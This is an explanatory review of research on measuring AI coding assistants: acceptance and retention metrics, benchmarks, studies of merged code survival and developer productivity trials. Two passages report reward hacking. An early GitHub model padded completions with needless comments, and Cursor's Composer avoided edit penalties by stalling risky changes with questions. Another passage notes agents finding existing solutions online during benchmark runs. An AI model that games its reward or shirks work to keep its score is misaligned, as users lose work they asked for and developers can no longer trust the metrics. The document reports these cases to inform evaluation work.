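According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, published in October 2025, the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many characters from accepted suggestions are still in the code later. A new model raised this count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

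Counting characters gives longer suggestions more weight and detects code that people accept but soon delete. Google uses a similar measure, the share of added characters still there after 30 minutes. *Smart Paste* (2025), which describes a Google tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, reports a share of 58% for that tool. The share for Google's ordinary code completion was 54%, so almost half of the accepted text was gone by then.

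Counting retained characters can mislead in the opposite direction from the acceptance rate, because a long-winded solution scores higher than a concise one. Unnecessary comments may also survive because nobody bothers to delete them. During training, an early version of GitHub's model produced overlong completions with too many comments. This was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. GitHub responded by penalising needless comments.

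Cursor trains its inline completion model, Tab, directly on what users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method in September 2025 with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

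0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This rule resembles Mozannar and colleagues' formula, but it assumes that checking any suggestion takes a quarter of the time it would save if accepted. In the earlier example, the model would show the line but not the function, which falls just below the threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion, which should make this assumption less of a problem.

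Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. GitHub published similar figures in November 2025 for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes near the cursor as well as at it. Multiplying the two changes gives a rough estimate of how many suggestions people accepted, if they had as many opportunities as before:

| Update in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (estimate) |
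|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | No change |
| Cursor, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April update seems to have led people to accept many more suggestions. After the other three, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter, but people accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and were interrupted less often. GitHub says that reducing interruptions was its aim in May, after developers complained of seeing too many suggestions. Someone who saw only the higher acceptance rates might wrongly conclude that the assistants were contributing more code.

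By late 2026, Microsoft's teams were judging new Copilot models on several measures. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* lists suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored, characters retained at two points in time, and whether people keep using the feature. The teams train the model using grades from another language model rather than acceptance. That model grades each proposed edit as good or bad, based on whether it is necessary as well as correct.

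These measures don't always improve together. With the teams' newest model and changes to the editor, users dismissed 10% fewer suggestions, but the number of accepted and retained characters fell slightly. Neither difference was statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. Even with perfect data, the teams would have to decide how much useful code to give up to avoid an interruption.

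Cursor evaluates coding agents partly by their Keep Rate, the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods of time (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). Cursor also has a language model read the user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests the work was satisfactory, while a pasted error message suggests it wasn't. This can detect failures that the Keep Rate would miss, such as when the user leaves broken code in place and asks the agent to fix it.

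Cursor has used such reactions to train its own agent model, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, after this training, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

The training also produced new kinds of reward hacking. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began to put off risky changes by asking the user questions, and the amount of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward. Any persistence rate that counts only the code an agent writes has this weakness, because the agent can raise its rate by attempting only easy work.

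## Is a coding agent's pull request a useful starting point?

An agent's pull request often contains much of a finished change, but it can need a lot of work before a project will accept it. When open-source maintainers reviewed changes written by models from 2024 and 2025, they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Models from late 2026 can meet demanding standards much more often. There are only rough estimates of how long the remaining work takes, so it is still unclear how much time a typical pull request saves. Once merged, agents' code seems to last about as long as other code, but this is weak evidence that the pull request was a useful starting point.

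### How much work remains

Most benchmarks for agents run the agent's code against the tests that came with the human solution. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared this kind of scoring with a full review in its August 2025 *Research Update*. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent worked alone and could not see the tests.

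Its code passed the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the pull requests to see whether a maintainer could merge them as they stood. None was ready. The researchers sorted the problems into five kinds:

| Problem | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
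| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as fragile or long-winded code | 64% | 50% |

All 15 had at least three of these problems. The main function probably worked in pull requests that passed the tests, but they were about as likely as the others to have the remaining problems.

One issue asked for a function that extracts part of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several pieces. The agent's version counts the characters in a way that always gives at least one, then checks whether the count is zero. The check is harmless, but anyone who reads the function later has to work out that the count can never be zero.

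METR also estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. Writing the changes from scratch had taken 78 minutes on average:

| Pull requests | Estimated repair time | Difference from 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 that passed | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |
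| 11 that failed | about 48 minutes | about 30 minutes |
| All 15 | 42 minutes | 36 minutes |

Going by these figures, even the failing pull requests look like useful starting points, as did much of the failing code in Dibia and colleagues' study. But the savings in the last column are estimates, because no one repaired the code. METR's researchers estimated the repair times by comparing each pull request with the maintainer's finished solution, which a developer doing the repair would not have, and they describe the estimates as very rough.

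The 78 minutes is also an average over all the issues, and the agent may have passed the tests mostly on the quicker ones. If the four it passed had taken a maintainer 45 minutes each, starting from its code would have saved 19 minutes instead of 52. With only four pull requests, one unusual issue could change the average a lot.

The comparison also leaves out the time a developer spends writing instructions and reviewing the result. The maintainers' own solutions to these issues changed more than 500 lines on average, so there could be a lot to read. If a developer spent 10 minutes writing instructions and 25 reviewing, the average difference of 36 minutes would shrink to one minute. The issues came from METR's randomised trial of developer speed, in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI.

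Other developers might need less time than METR estimated. The two projects have strict rules about tests and documentation, but a small company might merge some of this code unchanged. A developer can also ask the agent to add missing documentation instead of writing it by hand. METR used a simple agent and gave it only one attempt at each pull request that METR reviewed. A better agent, or one more round of instructions, might have left less for a person to do.

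### What maintainers thought of agents' changes

Researchers who compare code with a finished solution may be stricter or more lenient than the people who run a project. METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers to review 296 pull requests by AI models. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and the others on the programming tools Sphinx and pytest. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for unfair tests.

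Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. All 296 came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They said whether they would merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason for any request.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ about what is good enough, so a rejection does not always mean that a change is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

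After the adjustment, the models' merge scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. This probably made little difference, because maintainers reviewed a sample of failing changes and would have merged a fix for only one of 27 issues.

A merge decision is a poor measure of a starting point because a nearly finished change and a useless one both count as failures. The maintainers also rated, from 0% to 100%, how much progress each change made towards something they could merge. Of METR's measures, this rating comes closest to the value of a starting point, because unfinished work earns credit and the maintainers knew what the project required. Dibia and colleagues' participants rated short functions, whereas these maintainers judged changes to their own projects.

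METR counted how often a change was at least 80% of the way there. The gaps it reports, with and without the adjustment, also make it possible to work out roughly how the average model did:

| | AI changes (approximate) | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Passed and rated at least 80% of the way to a merge | 34% | 85% |
| Passed and accepted by the maintainer | 23% | 68% |

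The easier standard raised the models' success rate from about 23% to 34%. About 11 in every 100 attempts were therefore close to a merge but fell short, and some of these could have been excellent starting points. Even so, about four in ten of the AI changes that passed the tests were rated less than 80% of the way to a merge. METR judged that the ratings led to much the same conclusion as the merge decisions.

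A progress rating doesn't measure time saved. The human solutions in this study changed about 17 lines on average, but even in a change that short, one wrong line can take a long time to find. The 80% threshold also leaves out useful work, since a change rated at 60% might still save half the effort. METR gave no credit to changes that failed the tests, although a failing change can need only a small fix.

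The reasons for rejection show some improvement that the merge rate doesn't. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But many more of Opus 4's rejected changes passed the tests and had only quality problems, such as ignoring the project's conventions. A developer would probably rather start from one of these than from code that didn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models.

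METR warns against treating the results as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers were reviewing work on old issues and could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. They also ignored missing tests, which made their reviews more lenient. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, now more than a year old.

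OpenAI has also stopped using the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes flawed tests and reports that benchmark material had leaked into models' training data. A model that has memorised the original fix will do better on the tests, and probably in a maintainer's review too.

### Newer models and stricter grading

Benchmarks for newer models include some of the standards that maintainers apply. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and the grading rules, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The rules cover whether the code works, breaks anything else, changes only what it needs to and follows the project's style. In one check, the grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code. They should fail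 there, because tests that pass don't detect the problem the agent was asked to fix.

Some rules are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that broke them. An attempt that breaks any blocker scores zero. Other attempts score according to how many rules they satisfy and how important those rules are.

This makes FrontierCode a strict test of finished work, but it can badly underrate code as a starting point. One task is to write a function that prints all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output is the same for now, but the lines could end up in different places if someone later changes the function. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the whole change scores zero, even though a developer who spotted the problem could probably fix it in a few minutes.

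Opus 4.8 had the highest score in June 2026, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced stricter rules and larger tasks, whose reference solutions changed 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1.

Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, describes a separate benchmark of 100 tasks that also has blockers and gives partial credit. Practising engineers wrote the requests, which are about 150 words long, while the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. These changes are similar in size to the ones in METR's 2025 study. The same two models did best on both newer benchmarks:

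| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 63.7% |

On FrontierCode, a blocked attempt scores zero and no attempt can score more than 100%, so Opus 5.5's average of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of its attempts avoided every blocker. In METR's August 2025 study, none of the 15 pull requests was ready to merge. The two evaluations used different tasks and graders, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but current agents can produce large changes that meet many of a maintainer's requirements.

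Agents' results also vary between attempts. On 80 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs. The tasks are harder than average because Pigott selected them to challenge current models. Still, a developer who gives an agent work this difficult can't assume from one success that the next pull request needs no review.

Internet access can make an agent look more capable than it is, because the agent may find an existing solution, which someone with a new problem won't have. METR's 2025 study excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition gives such runs a score of zero but allows ordinary use of the internet.

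These benchmarks give a more current picture than the METR studies, but they don't record how long a person would take to finish an incomplete change. Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents, although its benchmark doesn't make them look close to perfect. The company says models still have trouble working out what users want and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in.

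### Pull requests in real projects

On GitHub, projects merge most pull requests from the leading agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates the chance of a merge at 84.3% for Claude and 73.5% for Codex, the two highest rates among the five agents it covers. The estimates account for differences between time periods because agents and how people use them have changed.

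These rates are far higher than the roughly 23% that METR's maintainers would have accepted, but the situations differ. On GitHub, developers choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for several revisions before merging. Many projects also have lower standards than scikit-learn, and the person who approves the merge may also have asked for the work, as in Hua's study.

A merge can also hide a good deal of human work. For their study of merged code, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, examined the history of 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to agents:

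| Who made the substantive code changes | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| The agent alone | 67.1% |
| Both the agent and a person | 21.8% |
| A person alone | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 4.9% |

In about a fifth of these pull requests, a person visibly built on the agent's code or worked alongside it. These come closest to using the agent's code as a starting point. The history doesn't show how long the person spent, whether the agent's part saved them time, or how much guidance a person gave the agent when it wrote all the code. The pull requests date from 2025, and newer agents may need fewer corrections.

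Some pull requests need fixing after they are merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that the odds of needing another pull request to fix them were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Both rates were low. Rahman and colleagues cite them as 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people within 30 days, a difference of about 13 fixes per 1,000 merged pull requests.

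The same agent made 69.6% of those fixes. Using the agent may take less of a developer's time than repairing the code by hand, but someone still has to notice the problem and check the result. Problem changes were hard to identify in advance because they looked much like the others when developers merged them. The clearest warning sign was a large number of commits (saved sets of changes) in the original pull request.

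Projects sometimes reverse a change after merging it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. Projects reversed Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the human rate. A reversed change was usually a poor finished product, but a developer might still reuse parts of it.

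Kraishan also counted later commits to the files that each pull request had changed. The counts for Claude Code and human pull requests differed only negligibly. When Kraishan divided each count by the size of the pull request, Claude Code had the lowest figure of any group, well below the human one. An agent that makes large pull requests will tend to do well on this second measure even if its files receive just as many later commits.

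### How long merged code lasts

Code survival is how long merged code lasts before someone changes or deletes it. Interest in the measure grew after GitClear, a company that analyses software projects, reported that developers were replacing or revising more new code within two weeks as AI assistants spread. If agents' code needs rewriting soon after a merge, the project may lose the time it saved at the start.

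In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. People wrote 1,327 of the pull requests, and agents, mostly Copilot, Codex and Devin, wrote the rest. Nearly all the lines were merged in the first seven months of 2025, and the researchers followed each one from its merge until someone changed it or until the end of 2025.

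They compared agents' code with human code in the same project, because some projects rewrite everything more often than others. Their main result is a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' lines change divided by the rate at which human lines change. If 10 of every 1,000 surviving human lines change in a given week, a ratio of 0.8 would mean that 8 of every 1,000 surviving agent lines do. A ratio above 1 would mean that agents' code changes sooner.

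The ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agents' lines lasted slightly longer. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines. Codex and Copilot accounted for the difference, with ratios of 0.69 and 0.75, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code. In the first two weeks, when GitClear's concern would apply most directly, agent and human code changed at almost the same rate.

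Every pull request has equal weight in these figures, so a change of 10 lines counts as much as one of 10,000. When the researchers weighted every line equally instead, the ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20), and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### How the method can decide the result

In November 2026, the same researchers reanalyzed this code in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. Other studies had disagreed about whether agents' code lasted longer than people's. The researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying nine choices that such studies have to make.

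Devin's results depend heavily on a few large pull requests. Overall, developers later changed 21.5% of Devin's lines, compared with 25.0% of human lines, which makes Devin's code look more durable. But one of Devin's 412 pull requests added 36,537 lines, almost 42% of all its code in the study, and developers changed only 4.8% of those lines. Outside Devin's five largest pull requests, they changed 37.5% of the lines.

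The verdict therefore depends on what counts as one unit, and on which pull requests the study includes. These ratios compare Devin's code with human code from all the projects:

| How the researchers compared the code | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of neighbouring lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |
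| Each line counts once, without the largest Devin pull request | 1.42 | 0.87 to 2.34 |
| Each line counts once, with at least eight months of records after the merge | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.90 |

Devin's result is worse in the last row because requiring eight months of records removed 142 of its pull requests, including the huge one, not because researchers watched the code for longer. When the researchers watched the same smaller group for only five months, the ratio was almost unchanged at 1.72.

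Most of these intervals include 1, so they are compatible with no difference. Researchers can easily miss this uncertainty if they treat every line as independent evidence, because one commit may change hundreds of lines, for example when a developer applies a new formatting rule. Treating Devin's lines as independent made the confidence intervals about 50 times too narrow. Under that assumption, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared Devin's code with code from all the projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner. Only three did so after the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

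Mistakes in tracking lines can matter too. Some researchers check whether the same text is still at the same line number. Adding a line at the top of a file moves everything below it down, so unchanged lines may appear to have changed. In a manual check, only about 36% of the changes this method reported were real. Following the text itself was right about 99% of the time.

The results were more consistent for the agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot and Codex. Under most analysis choices, the size of the difference changed, but these agents' code still lasted at least as long as human code. When Rahman and colleagues compared Devin only with human code in the same projects, none of their analyses found a difference. But only 31 projects had both kinds of code, so the analyses could have missed a moderate difference.

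The code in both papers comes from pull requests merged before August 2025, and the human group probably includes some code that people wrote with AI help. The results give little support to the fear that agents' code from that period was disposable, but they can't show how long code from current agents will last.

### Does survival show value?

Code can survive because it works well or because nobody uses it. An agent might add a feature that no customer ever opens, and the code would stay unchanged for years. Developers may also leave confusing code alone because they fear breaking something. But useful code may change often because people keep asking for improvements.

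The data suggest that survival depends heavily on where the code is. In *Will It Survive?*, a model that used only a file's size and how often it had changed recently predicted further changes better than models that used the words in the file's code. Lines in test files also lasted longer than other lines, and the supervised agents had written a larger share of their lines there. Together, test files and each file's history explained about a quarter of the difference in survival between agents' code and human code.

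Survival is an even worse measure of a starting point, because a starting point is meant to be changed. A developer might ask an agent for a rough version of a booking page, show it to customers, and replace nearly all of it a week later. The rough version would count as short-lived code even if it had kept the developer from spending several days building the wrong thing.

Researchers also start tracking the code at the merge, when developers may already have done much of the work of revising it. If an agent writes 200 lines and a developer rewrites 150 of them before merging, researchers track the final version, including the developer's lines, and don't record the rewriting. They leave out pull requests that developers closed without merging, which include the worst starting points.

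Survival data are more informative when they show why code changed. A new feature built on an agent's work suggests the work was useful, while a bug fix counts against its net value. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. The difference was small, and the researchers identified the fixes from keywords in developers' descriptions, which can be misleading.

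Xia and Miller (2026) found a larger difference in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, a study of 182 projects. According to Rahman and colleagues, the study found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code overall, but that developers changed it to fix defects at 1.49 times the rate for human code. When Rahman and colleagues ran this type of analysis on their own data, the result depended on how they classified the commits. Keyword rules agreed poorly with a person's judgement (a kappa of 0.38), while language models that read the whole change agreed much better (0.69 to 0.72).

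Even a perfect count of bug fixes would cover only the problems that appear after the merge. METR proposes a more direct study, which would compare how long developers take to finish a change with and without an agent. The difference would be the agent's net value, as long as the study also counted the time spent on pull requests that developers abandoned.

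## Do programmers finish tasks faster with an assistant?

Programmers often finish tasks faster with an assistant, but the gain varies widely, and one group of experts was slower. Randomised controlled trials assign the assistant to people or tasks by chance. Their results range from 56% less time for freelancers who wrote a small program in 2022 to 19% more time for experienced developers who worked on large projects they knew well in early 2025.

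Developers are probably faster with the agents released since then. The size of the speedup has become hard to measure because many developers no longer want to work without AI, even for a study.

### A small web server

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial behind the best-known figure, a 55.8% cut in working time. The researchers came from Microsoft, MIT and GitHub, which sells Copilot. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly assigned 45 to use the Codex version of Copilot.

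Everyone had the same task, writing a toy web server in JavaScript. The server only had to read the text of a request and return the right text, such as the contents of a file, or an error code if the file didn't exist. It didn't have to handle network traffic. Participants could see the 12 tests their code had to pass, and they were timed until it passed them all. Their pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

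The 35 people who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the 35 who finished without it took 161 minutes. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time runs from 21% to 89%, so Copilot almost certainly helped, but the gain could be modest or enormous. The four slowest finishers all worked without Copilot and took more than five hours each, but the result held when the researchers left them out.

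People with fewer years of experience seemed to gain more, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Those who programmed for more hours a day also gained more (p = 0.02).

This task suited an assistant well because it was short and self-contained, and the training data probably included many similar programs. Peng and colleagues assessed the quality of the code only with the 12 tests.

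According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study that extended the question to a broader population found a smaller effect than GitHub did. A trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed* (2024), found that developers with AI were about 21% faster on a task meant to resemble work at a large company.

### Trials at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied people doing their normal jobs. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had each given Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. The researchers counted how many pull requests each developer completed per week:

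| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers analysed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| Dates | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| What chance decided | Which people or teams had access | Which people had access | When each team got access |
| Change in pull requests among users | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| Standard error, in percentage points | 13 | 19 | 43 |
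| Weight in the combined result | 64% | 30% | 6% |

The combined estimate is a 26% increase, with a standard error of 10.3 points. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

The result is imprecise even with 4,867 developers, because output varies a lot from week to week and Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in most weeks. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers but has little influence on the result. All its teams had Copilot within about six weeks, which left little time to compare developers who had it with those who didn't.

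The 26% applies to developers who started using Copilot because of the trial, and many people with access never tried it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Five months later, after two reminder emails, the share reached 42.5%.

Comparing Copilot users with non-users would be misleading, because people who sign up may already be more productive. Cui and colleagues therefore compared developers who were randomly offered Copilot with those who were not. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with the offer completed 3.9% more pull requests, and the share of them using Copilot was only about 18 percentage points higher. If the offer affected only the people who took it up, the gain per user was 3.9% ÷ 0.18, or about 22%.

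The same division raises the standard error from 3.8 points for the effect of the offer to 22 points for the gain per user. The headline estimate is less uncertain because it gives more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use of Copilot.

Another trial at Accenture ended early when layoffs affected 42% of its participants. The estimate from its incomplete data was 39% fewer pull requests with the assistant, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this trial would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

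Recent hires at Microsoft completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot, while longer-serving developers completed 13% more. Junior developers completed 40% more and senior developers 7% more. Both differences are in the same direction as Peng and colleagues' result, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13).

More pull requests don't necessarily mean faster work, since developers could split the same work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. If size did stay stable and people worked the same hours, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each one (1 ÷ 1.26 = 0.79).

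### Experts who were slower with AI

METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Sixteen open-source developers listed 246 real issues in their own projects, and the trial randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI use. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in developers' skill couldn't explain the result.

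The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Their reported times included any revisions a reviewer asked for.

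Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. The issues where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long developers had expected them to take without it, and this estimate adjusts for that. Without the adjustment, the difference in average times was 34%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. For an issue that would take two hours without AI, these percentages work out as follows:

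| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 91 minutes |
| What they believed afterwards | 96 minutes |
| What METR measured | 143 minutes |

Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long issues took, both with and without AI, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe directly.

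People can also underestimate an assistant. In the web server trial, participants who had used Copilot estimated, on average, that it had made them 35% more productive, when it had more than doubled their speed. The group without Copilot gave the same average estimate after watching a one-minute video about it. This suggests that people's estimates may depend more on what they expect from an assistant than on what happened while they used it.

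### What may have slowed them down

METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. It found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other nine. It warns that 16 people are too few for firm conclusions about any single cause.

Overconfidence is one of the five factors. Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, which should have limited the time they lost, but they hadn't noticed the slowdown.

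The developers' expertise also left less room for improvement. AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best, and several said it helped most with unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI.

The problems were worse in large projects. Developers said that the AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo. It also lacked information that nobody had written down. For example, one developer described a line that had to stay because of an unusual case involving older data.

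The fifth cause is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and often spent time reading or testing the ones they rejected. One "wasted at least an hour" on an AI attempt before discarding it and writing the code by hand. 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

Neither lack of practice with the tools nor a new editor seems to explain the slowdown. Fewer than half the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Most developers used similar editors with and without AI, and these developers' issues still took 24% longer with AI.

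AI may also have led developers to do more than the issue required. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the issue's expected length, although this could be chance (p = 0.16). But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their work were slowed less than the others, which is evidence against extra work as the cause of the slowdown.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. They may have accepted a slower pace in return for easier work, which is a benefit that task times don't capture.

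### Comparing the trials

The trials differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain their results:

| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | METR, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What chance assigned | People | People or teams | Tasks |
| Participants | 95 freelancers | 4,867 company developers | 16 open-source developers |
| Work | One small program | Normal work | Real issues in familiar projects |
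| Assistant | Copilot, 2022 | Copilot, 2022 to 2023 | Mostly Cursor, 2025 |
| Outcome | Time to pass 12 tests | Pull requests per week | Time per issue, including revisions |
| Result with AI | 56% less time | 26% more pull requests | 19% more time |

The kind of work is a more likely reason for the pattern than the quality of the models. Better models can't explain it, because the slowdown came from the trial with the newest ones. Freelancers who were starting from scratch with a list of tests had much to gain from plausible code. Maintainers who already knew what to write had less to gain, and their projects had more rules that the suggested code could break.

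*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a similar pattern across a larger set of studies. It expressed effects in standard deviations to compare studies that measured different outcomes. The average gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The gains in companies and open-source projects were not significantly different from zero.

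The setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. But field studies also tend to use different outcomes and more experienced participants, so the setting itself may not be the cause. The choice of outcome can matter a great deal. In their systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, while a typical study used about five.

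### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, while agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and described them as unreliable.

The trial covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR (2026) estimated the effects separately:

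| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. In its post, METR described the first follow-up result as "a speedup of -18%", which some people who reposted it misread as AI making developers 18% slower. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to other posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The figure comes from only ten people, and both intervals in the follow-up include no change.

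The change from +19% to −18% also doesn't show how much the same people improved. Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and their result in the first trial may have differed from the whole group's.

### Who and what the trial missed

The main problem was that developers avoided working without AI. They could expect to do about half their submitted tasks without it if they joined the trial, and a growing number refused. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred others.

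Those who did join could choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that might take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which would take two hours by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 1.9 hours and the other three to one hour. Doing all ten with AI would take 16.3 hours instead of 20, a saving of 18.5%. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 5%.

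If the developers who refuse to work without AI are the ones who benefit most from it, their absence biases the result in the same direction. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It adds that the refusals seem to involve a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

This argument works only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. If they had no idea, keeping some tasks out of the trial would make it smaller but wouldn't bias it.

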